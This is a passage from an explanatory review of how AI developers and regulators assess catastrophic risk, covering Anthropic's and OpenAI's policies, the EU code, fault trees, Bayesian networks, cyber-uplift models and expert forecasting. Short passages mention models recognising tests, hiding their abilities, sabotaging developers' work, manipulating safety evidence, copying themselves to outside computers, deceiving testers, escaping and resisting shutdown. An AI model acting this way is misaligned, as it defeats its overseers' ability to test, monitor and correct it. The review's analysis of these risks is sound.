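In place of the pause pledge, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. They cover its public models and some that it uses only internally. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger. Anthropic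 has said that it will quantify risk in the reports, but the policy does not require it to state a probability.

Opinion on the exchange is divided. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, because they thought a public report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract less attention than a pause. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because a footnote in the old policy already contained an escape clause for cases where competitors did not match Anthropic's safeguards. They still point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. This suggests that readers will learn more about Anthropic's reasoning under the new policy but have less assurance about what the company will do.

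Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model also matters, because the policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers such a model and has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks for a review. A model can qualify if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to automated research. For example, if developers' effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth. METR's range for Anthropic's recent speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values below and above a doubling. METR's measure may not match the policy's exactly, but on those figures nobody could show that the pace had doubled or rule it out. Here the burden of proof is reversed, because the threshold counts as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it has been.

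Even a company that keeps all its promises controls only its own models. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that current policies deal mainly with prevention and include little about what companies, governments and infrastructure operators would do together if prevention failed. For instance, no company has a clear plan for a model that copies itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each party would file its planned responses in advance.

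### Why a capability score is not a risk

A score on a biology test may show that a model could help an attacker, but it does not show how many attackers there are, whether they would use the model or what would stop them. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model. Suppose that two developers have the same model, and that one in every hundred attacks made with its help would succeed. The first developer gives only vetted laboratories access, and someone attempts an attack with the model once every ten years. The second publishes the weights, and five groups attempt an attack each year. The test scores are the same, but the first developer should expect one successful attack every 1,000 years, and the second should expect one every 20 years.

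Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the risk itself. A risk threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, set capability thresholds accordingly, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic have published capability thresholds but not the level of risk they consider acceptable. OpenAI defines how much harm counts as severe but not how small the chance of it must be.

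The best defence of capability thresholds is that developers can measure capabilities now, while nobody has reliable figures for attackers' intentions. An imperfect measurement may be more useful than a risk estimate built mostly on guesses. But this defence has weakened as test results have become more ambiguous and models have learned to recognise tests.

A preference for what can be measured also affects which dangers receive attention. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that tests can measure the relevant ability. OpenAI thinks nuclear risks are probably more severe than radiological ones, but it cannot study them fully because much of the necessary knowledge is secret. It has therefore put nuclear weapons on a list for further research, where no threshold applies, instead of tracking them closely.

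### Safety cases

As tests have become less decisive, developers have turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In October 2024, Anthropic took a step in this direction by replacing tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that its models were far enough from the thresholds. For future models, it has also stopped specifying lists of controls because it found them too rigid, and instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk.

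A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that releasing a model will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporting claims might be that attackers cannot get the model to help them, that monitors will catch any who do before they cause much harm, and that vetted users can be trusted. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of paid attempts to defeat the safeguards. Reviewers can then identify the weakest claim, which makes the reasoning easier to criticise than a single verdict of "safe".

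Developers need different evidence as models improve. At first, a developer can argue that a model will not sabotage the developer's work by showing that the model could not do so unnoticed. Later, the developer must also show that it restricts and monitors what the model does, or that the model has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind the safety case, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

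Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases are no substitute for risk models. A safety case is not meant to cover every route to harm, and it does not estimate how likely or severe the harm is. A convincing argument about biological weapons therefore provides no information about a chain of failures in the banking system. Touzet and colleagues would use a full causal model of the risk as evidence within the safety case. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree widely about whether an argument is strong enough. It thinks third parties should ultimately judge, but for now it mostly judges its own arguments.

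### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to conventional risk management. It is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined.

Under the code, developers of the most capable models must examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, they model how the harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity, in words if they have no numbers. They must also set acceptance criteria, including tiers of risk defined by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier the model has not reached. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin, because the model may improve after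 the assessment, testers may have missed some of its abilities, and attackers may get round the safeguards.

The EU has therefore kept capability thresholds and added risk modelling. It has not set a maximum risk or the size of the margin, and Anthropic's experience suggests why choosing a number would be difficult. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between the models it tested and the danger level. At ninefold growth a year, that buffer lasts nearly ten months, and at double that pace, or 81-fold growth a year, it lasts less than five. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer. OpenAI allows for error without a fixed number. It treats any single set of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and if the model may be hiding its abilities, OpenAI can assume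 a cautious upper bound instead.

The code and similar laws have widened the range of risks that companies' written policies cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how its practices fit the European code and Californian law, includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the company deals with its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

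It is harder to tell whether companies do what these documents promise. Under the code, developers send their detailed reports on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. The AI Act allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

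## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be calculated from its causal steps?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) computes the frequency of rare accidents from the probabilities of their component events. Engineers can sometimes use it to estimate how often to expect a disaster they have no record of, because they can count the smaller failures that would lead to it. For example, they can study the pumps, valves and operators whose failures would together melt a reactor core, even if they have never seen a core melt. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the rise of PRA to the Apollo space programme, from which it spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing.

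To apply this to AI, analysts need a risk model, which is a causal account of the steps from hazard to harm that estimates how likely and how severe each path is. Touzet and colleagues insist on both parts, because decision-makers need the estimates to choose which danger to deal with first, but the estimates give an incomplete picture of the danger without the causal paths.

### Fault trees and event trees

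The bank with the AI payment system put the yearly chance of losing $10 million to a fraudster at 0.01. A fault tree, which works back from an accident to its causes, can show where such a figure might come from. Suppose money leaves the bank only if the system accepts a fraudulent instruction and a fraud filter then lets the payment through. Both must happen, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. The filter lets a payment through if it is switched off or if it misjudges the payment. Either is enough, so the analyst joins these with an OR gate. If the two events are independent, the probability that at least one happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

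If, using invented figures, the system accepts 2 per cent of fraudulent instructions, the filter is off 1 per cent of the time, and the filter misjudges 4 per cent of fraudulent payments, then the filter fails with probability 0.01 + 0.04 − 0.0004 = 0.0496. The whole fraud works with probability 0.02 × 0.0496, or about one attempt in 1,000. The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. There are two here, and both include the system accepting the instruction. Making the system harder to deceive therefore protects against both, while keeping the filter switched on protects only against the combination in which it is off.

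An event tree runs forwards from an initial event, here the arrival of a fraudulent instruction. If the bank receives 25 fraudulent instructions a year and recovers stolen money in 60 per cent of cases, the branches are as follows.

| What becomes of a fraudulent instruction | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The system rejects it | 25 × 0.98 | 24.5 |
| The system accepts it, but the filter stops the payment | 25 × 0.02 × 0.9504 | 0.475 |
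| The money leaves and the bank recovers it | 25 × 0.02 × 0.0496 × 0.6 | 0.015 |
| The money leaves for good | 25 × 0.02 × 0.0496 × 0.4 | 0.010 |

The last line is a loss that the bank should expect about once a century. The bank could estimate it without waiting a century because most of the numbers behind it describe events that happen often enough to count. The Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts.

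### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards gives the probability that they all fail only if the failures are independent. The failures of the ten banks that shared one AI fraud filter were not independent. A common-cause failure is a single event that defeats several safeguards at once. Even if only a small share of failures are of this kind, they can account for most of the probability that all the safeguards fail.

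If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, that cause alone makes them fail together once in 1,000 times. The remaining failures, with probability 0.009 for each safeguard, coincide by chance with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total probability that both fail is then about 0.00108, about eleven times the probability if all failures were independent.

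With the shared cause, adding a third safeguard of the same kind reduces the probability of complete failure only from about 10.8 to 10.0 in 10,000, because the event that defeats the first two also defeats the third. If the safeguards failed independently, the third would make complete failure a hundred times less likely.

AI developers have reason to expect safeguards to fail from shared causes. If a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and uses a second copy to monitor the conversations, one cleverly worded request could get past both. Jackson and colleagues observe that AI abilities tend to rise together, so a model that helps with one stage of an attack probably helps with others too. They report that most current risk models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent. One reason is that accounting for correlations takes more work. A risk model with five parameters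 has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network makes such connections explicit in a diagram. Each node is something uncertain, and each arrow runs from an influence to whatever it affects. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values its influences can take.

Suppose that one fraudulent instruction in ten comes from someone with a very capable AI model. The bank's system accepts 11 per cent of these instructions, and the filter misses 32 per cent of the resulting payments. For everyone else, the figures are 1 per cent and 2 per cent. On average, the system accepts 2 per cent of instructions and the filter misses 5 per cent, much as before. Multiplying the averages gives one success in 1,000 attempts. The network gives 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0037, or nearly four in 1,000, because the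 people who get past the bank's system are mostly those best equipped to get past the filter.

The network can also incorporate new evidence. If the bank learns that its system has just accepted a fraudulent instruction, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the sender has a capable model from 10 to 55 per cent. The chance that the filter will miss the payment then rises from 5 to 18.5 per cent, which may justify calling in a human.

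*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks for deciding when AI has made cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. It favours them over fault trees, whose fixed structure is poorly suited to a changing system. It also cites their successful use for accidents with few records, such as ship collisions and chain reactions of accidents in industrial plants. However, the number of probabilities a network needs can grow very fast. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no influences requires 1,024 of them. Where records are missing, analysts must rely on experts' guesses, and the answer is only as good as those guesses. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to one another.

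### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, so Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing one to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Their framework, PRA for AI, therefore looks for hazards by examining four groups of system "aspects": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) and the parts of the world it could affect.

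For an AI system that orders medicines for hospitals, planning is a capability, pharmacy is a subject it knows, the authority to place orders is an affordance, and health care is the area it affects. Assessors look at the harm that both competence and incompetence could do. A system that plans poorly might order too little, while one that plans very well might buy up a scarce drug before other hospitals could. Assessors also consider how these factors combine, since the authority to place orders may be harmless in a system that cannot plan.

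The assessors then trace the path from aspect to harm in both directions. Working forwards from poor planning, they might find a shortage in one hospital. Working backwards from a national shortage, they might realise that hundreds of hospitals use the same system and would all make the same mistake in the same week. Working backwards therefore offers some protection against assessing only the dangers that everyone already discusses.

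Wisakanto and colleagues do not try to give each path an exact probability. Assessors choose bands of likelihood and severity that span orders of magnitude, using reference scales with worked examples so that different people mean roughly the same thing by each level. They write down their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card covering all the risks they assessed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the scheme as a ten-level matrix and give the formula it suggests for likelihood:

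P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Wide probability bands reflect how little is known, but multiplying them produces an even wider range. If each of the three factors lies in a tenfold band, the product can lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. For example, a capability with a probability of 0.1 to 1, misuse at 0.001 to 0.01 and harm at 0.01 to 0.1 give an answer between one in a million and one in 1,000. If that were a yearly risk of death, Britain's nuclear regulator would find the bottom of the range broadly acceptable and the top unacceptable. The extremes are less likely than the middle, but a report card that uses such bands is better suited to finding which dangers deserve closer study than to deciding whether a system meets a strict limit.

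### SaferAI's method

PRA for AI is broad, and Murray and colleagues think it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, examines fewer scenarios in more detail. They choose representative ones by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack. They describe each scenario with four quantities: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps.

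Next they set a baseline, which is the risk if AI gave attackers no useful help, and estimate how AI changes each quantity. The invented chain below shows the calculation. Each probability applies only if all the earlier steps have succeeded.

| | Attempts per year | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With AI | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.48 |

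AI at most doubles the probability of any one step, yet successful attacks increase from one every ten years to nearly one every two. If each success costs $5 million, the expected loss rises from $500,000 to $2.4 million a year. The difference of $1.9 million is the risk that AI adds, which researchers call uplift. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, there would be 0.96 successes a year.

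The most ambitious part of the method is estimating the with-AI figures. Murray and colleagues take a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty. They ask experts, in a structured procedure, how likely each step would be to succeed if attackers had an AI that could do every task up to a given point in the ranking. The answers form a table that links test results to step probabilities. A developer can then run the benchmark on a new model and use the table to estimate the new risk without consulting the experts again. The method could support claims such as "a model that scores above this level will, with 90 per cent confidence, raise expected damage above $1 billion a year".

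Experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and a Monte Carlo simulation includes those ranges in the calculation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. Suppose that in the with-AI chain, the probability of step 1 is between 0.4 and 0.8, step 2 between 0.2 and 0.6 and step 3 between 0.1 and 0.3, with every value in each range equally likely. The yearly number of successes could then be anything from 0.08 to 1.44. If the computer draws the values independently, the average is 0.48 and results near either end are rare. If an AI that is good at one step is good at them all, so that the values rise and fall together, the average increases to 0.57 and extreme results become more common.

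### What the nine cyber models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. These range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware and the disruption of electricity supplies. They preferred attacks that already happen often and dropped those to which they expected AI to add almost nothing. They built the baselines from published reports on cybercrime, mostly from the two or three years before criminals used AI widely, and had one expert review each baseline.

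They used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains security puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first matched the best results in October 2025, when leading models solved 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task.

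Filling in the tables took a lot of work. The ransomware model for small companies alone had ten quantities and five levels of difficulty for each benchmark, so each expert had to supply 50 estimates. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted completed only this model. For the other eight models, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human checked the results for implausible values.

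At the October 2025 level, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still for the AI that could do every task. Amateur invoice fraud showed the largest increase at the 2025 level. Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. No single one of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. They also built two pairs of scenarios that differed in victim size, to see whether AI would let attackers take on larger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for infrastructure.

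Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, but part of this fall may be an artefact of how the language model expressed its uncertainty. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very large losses that had raised the baseline average.

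The comparison between human and simulated experts is also discouraging. In the one scenario both groups estimated, they gave similar probabilities for the steps, but the humans expected AI to increase the total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some places over ten times as much. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They have shown that a team can calculate a sum in dollars from a test score, but not that the sum is right.

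### Missing pathways

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that no list of scenarios is complete, and the same objection applies to AI risk models. Experts at the workshop suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can still show that the risk exceeds an acceptable level, since adding more scenarios will not reduce the total. But it cannot show that a system is safe, which is the conclusion a developer usually wants before release.

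SaferAI's method has particular trouble with attacks that do not happen yet. If no amateurs currently attack a certain kind of plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. The analyst must instead estimate the absolute number of future attackers without a baseline. Murray and colleagues treat entirely new kinds of attack as beyond the method. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to search through every aspect of a system. This may turn up paths that a list of familiar attacks would miss, but it still depends on what the assessors can imagine.

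These gaps matter most for the largest catastrophes. In cybersecurity, analysts can draw on MITRE ATT&CK, an established catalogue of attackers' methods, and on years of incidents. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for biological weapons or loss of control. Murray and colleagues intend their method for those dangers too, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. An analyst could draw a chain for loss of control, from a model that deceives its testers to one that escapes and resists shutdown, but at present every probability in it would be a judgement, because nobody has counted how often these steps occur.

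### From a benchmark to the real world

The link between test scores and step probabilities is weak even where good benchmarks exist. Competition puzzles have known solutions and no active defender. Sometimes the benchmark does not test the relevant ability at all. The largest increase in the nine-scenario study came from invoice fraud, which depends on deceiving people, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests deception. The simulated experts justified their estimates by pointing out that existing models can write convincing personal messages and gather information about victims. That reasoning may well be correct, but it relies little on the benchmark scores that the calculation was supposed to be based on.

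Researchers can strengthen the link with controlled trials, in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it. The results could replace an expert's guess for one step or show that it was badly wrong. But such trials are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with a foreign intelligence service. They also measure only existing models, whereas experts can make estimates about the next one. The world without AI that serves as the baseline is also disappearing, because as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, new data will increasingly come from attacks that already involve it.

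Another reply is that a numerical link can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model implies that damage should rise tenfold and the following year's losses barely change, its makers have to explain why. Someone who predicted a "significant" increase could claim to have been right in either case. Being able to check predictions this way is an advantage for frequent crimes such as fraud, but it is of little use for disasters that may happen once or never.

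### False precision

A long calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. If an analyst overestimates the probability of each of three steps by a factor of two, the result is eight times too high, and with ten steps it is more than 1,000 times too high. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but people who share assumptions often err in the same direction. Many of the workshop's experts doubted that the available data justified building more detailed models, because extra detail adds guesses.

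Analysts can show how much the conclusion depends on each assumption. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this for a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It compares the added yearly harm with a reference level of $1 billion, and repeats the calculation for baseline losses of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion a year. If AI increased these losses by half a per cent, the added harm would be $0.5 billion, $2.5 billion or $5 billion, so the model would be below the reference level with the lowest baseline and above it with the other two.

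Murray and colleagues defend publishing uncertain numbers because experts can use them to find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may never discover that one expects ten attackers and the other 10,000. This is a good argument for putting numbers on the steps, where a disagreement can lead to an experiment or a search for data, but a weaker one for announcing the total as a single figure.

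The study by Murray and colleagues is unusually thorough, but its cyber models estimate average yearly damage, not the probability of a catastrophe. An average hides the difference between frequent losses and rare disasters, which Kaplan and Garrick drew risk curves to show. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find extreme losses hard to estimate, that the models would probably be more accurate if they treated such losses separately, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss.

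### Comparing safeguards when the total is wrong

A risk model may still help people choose between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order. They think such agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate total.

The with-AI chain, which gives 0.48 successful attacks a year, shows when this works. If stricter access controls left only a quarter of attackers with the model's help, 2.5 of the ten yearly attempts would have the with-AI success rate of 0.048 and 7.5 would have the old rate of 0.01, for a total of 0.195 a year. If potential victims instead improved their defences and halved the chance of the last step, the total would be 0.24. Access controls would therefore prevent more attacks. If there are 100 attempts a year, both totals are ten times too low, but access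 controls still prevent more attacks because the error changes both totals by the same factor.

A mistake about how much AI helps does not cancel out in this way. If the true with-AI success rate is 0.02 instead of 0.048, access controls leave 0.125 successes a year and better defences leave 0.1, so the ranking reverses. Analysts therefore need to vary the uncertain figures and check whether the ranking changes. Building several models with different structures, as climate scientists do, is a stronger test, provided the models do not all rely on the same expert's opinion.

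A ranking also does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could pick the best of its safeguards with some confidence and still not know whether to release the model.

### Opponents who adapt

Unlike a failing pump in a power station, an attacker looks for the weakest part of a defence, but most AI risk models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence. The nine cyber models largely leave out how defenders would respond to AI, partly because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

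This can make even a comparison of safeguards misleading. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year and can choose between two routes, one with a 1 per cent success rate and the other with 0.8 per cent. They all use the better route, so they succeed 0.1 times a year on average. One proposed safeguard cuts that route's success rate to a tenth and leaves the other route unchanged. Another halves the success rate of both routes.

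| | Successes per year if attackers keep to their route | Successes per year if attackers switch |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Better route made ten times harder | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Both routes made twice as hard | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A fixed model favours concentrating on one route by a factor of five. Once attackers can switch, protecting both routes is the better choice.

Analysts could add such reactions by letting probabilities change over time, or by simulating attackers and defenders who respond to one another. Each addition needs more figures that nobody has. Analysts could instead keep the models simple and revise them whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. The workshop's participants generally favoured revisions prompted by events over relying only on a fixed timetable, but some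 feared that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up. A simpler precaution when comparing safeguards is to let the attackers in the model take the best route still open to them before ranking the safeguards.

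## How far can expert judgement supply the missing probabilities?

There are no records from which to estimate most of the numbers in an AI risk model, so analysts ask experts for them. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining such judgements. It is structured because unguided groups tend to follow their most senior or confident member, and people usually give ranges that are too narrow. Touzet and colleagues also want analysts to check the experts' calibration. When a well-calibrated expert gives events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them happen.

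### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, the experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment. However, answers can settle because people drift towards the majority, so convergence does not show that the group is right.

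The ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which combines experts' estimates without aiming for agreement. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The group then compares and discusses the answers, and often finds that people understood the question differently. For example, one expert may count any attacker who used a chatbot for translation as "AI-assisted", while another counts only attackers who would have failed without AI. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the coordinator averages the results.

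Both methods usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, the true answer should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value about once, between the lowest and middle values about nine times, between the middle and highest values about nine times, and above the highest value about once.

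Suppose the truth falls outside Anna's ranges 4 times in 20 and outside Ben's 8 times, split evenly between too high and too low. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is about 0.62 for Anna and 0.006 for Ben. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, so that experts can't score well just by giving very wide ones. Even if Ben's narrower ranges are twice as informative, Anna gets about 50 times his weight. Analysts have used the method for volcanic eruptions and nuclear safety, where test questions can closely resemble the real ones. For an AI catastrophe, they would have to assume that someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores is also good at judging the chance of extinction.

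### Choosing a pooling rule

Even when a coordinator collects estimates carefully, someone must still choose how to combine them. Suppose three experts put the chance of a serious accident at 0.1, 1 and 30 per cent. The table shows three common ways of pooling their estimates, and what happens if one estimate becomes more extreme. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

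| Pooling rule | Original estimates | If the highest rises to 60% | If the lowest falls to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.4% | 20.4% | 10.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.16% |

If a regulator's limit is 5 per cent, the accident risk is too high under the arithmetic mean but acceptable under the other two rules, even though all three use the same expert estimates.

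The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, because a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 30 per cent already implies a 10 per cent chance of an accident. The geometric mean handles new evidence more consistently. If all three experts accept evidence that doubles their odds, the pooled odds also double, whereas the odds implied by the arithmetic mean rise by only two-thirds. But under the geometric mean, a single expert who answers "zero" brings the pooled figure to zero. The median protects against extreme answers at either end, but it also ignores an outlier who happens to be right. Most of the AI studies below report medians, which give little information about how alarmed the most worried experts are.

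### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, tested whether discussion could narrow such differences. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on other subjects. They forecast alone, then in teams, and had incentives to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

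Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically weighing clues, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when the future is too distant for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

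By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, shows that participants had given little probability to the AI progress that then occurred.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
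| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Forecasters overestimated progress in at least one technology, renewable hydrogen. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but extending existing trends did at least as well.

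The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risk. Weighting the participants by their track record, as Cooke's method does, would therefore not clearly favour either side's estimates of extinction risk. The finding is provisional, because there were only 38 questions and many concerned subjects other than AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already pointed out the underlying difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which is that tournaments reward accuracy, but feedback on existential risks comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

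### Biological risk and two opposite errors

A narrower question should be easier for experts, because they can connect it to what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached certain abilities.

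The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. According to tests in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model reached it within months of the survey. The experts' own figures therefore implied a risk five times their baseline.

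The study also shows why conditional questions are useful. When participants supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert's estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they also supposed that companies protected their models against attempts to get round the safeguards and that the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. A government could use that comparison even if it distrusted both estimates, although nobody has yet tested whether these measures would work as well as the experts believe.

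A laboratory trial then revealed an error in the other direction. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

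| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual figures were about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it did not show the large benefit that most forecasters had predicted. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the worst predictions, though the sample was too small to establish that superforecasters are generally better at predicting such results.

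The two studies suggest that experts expected AI to pass a written test later than it did, and to help beginners with laboratory work more than it did. A developer might conclude from the test that the danger had arrived and from the trial that it had not, so the errors do not simply cancel. Newer models could change the conclusion drawn from the trial.

After learning the results, forecasters who answered both surveys lowered their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and their estimates under various possible future results moved much closer together. Parry and colleagues think that seeing the results and one another's forecasts helped build consensus. Such agreement can still be fragile. When asked about a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the middle half of respondents predicted that 6 to 7.5 per cent of AI-assisted novices would succeed,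 but four successes in a group of that size are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 13 per cent, even before allowing for better models.

### What the 2026 panel expects

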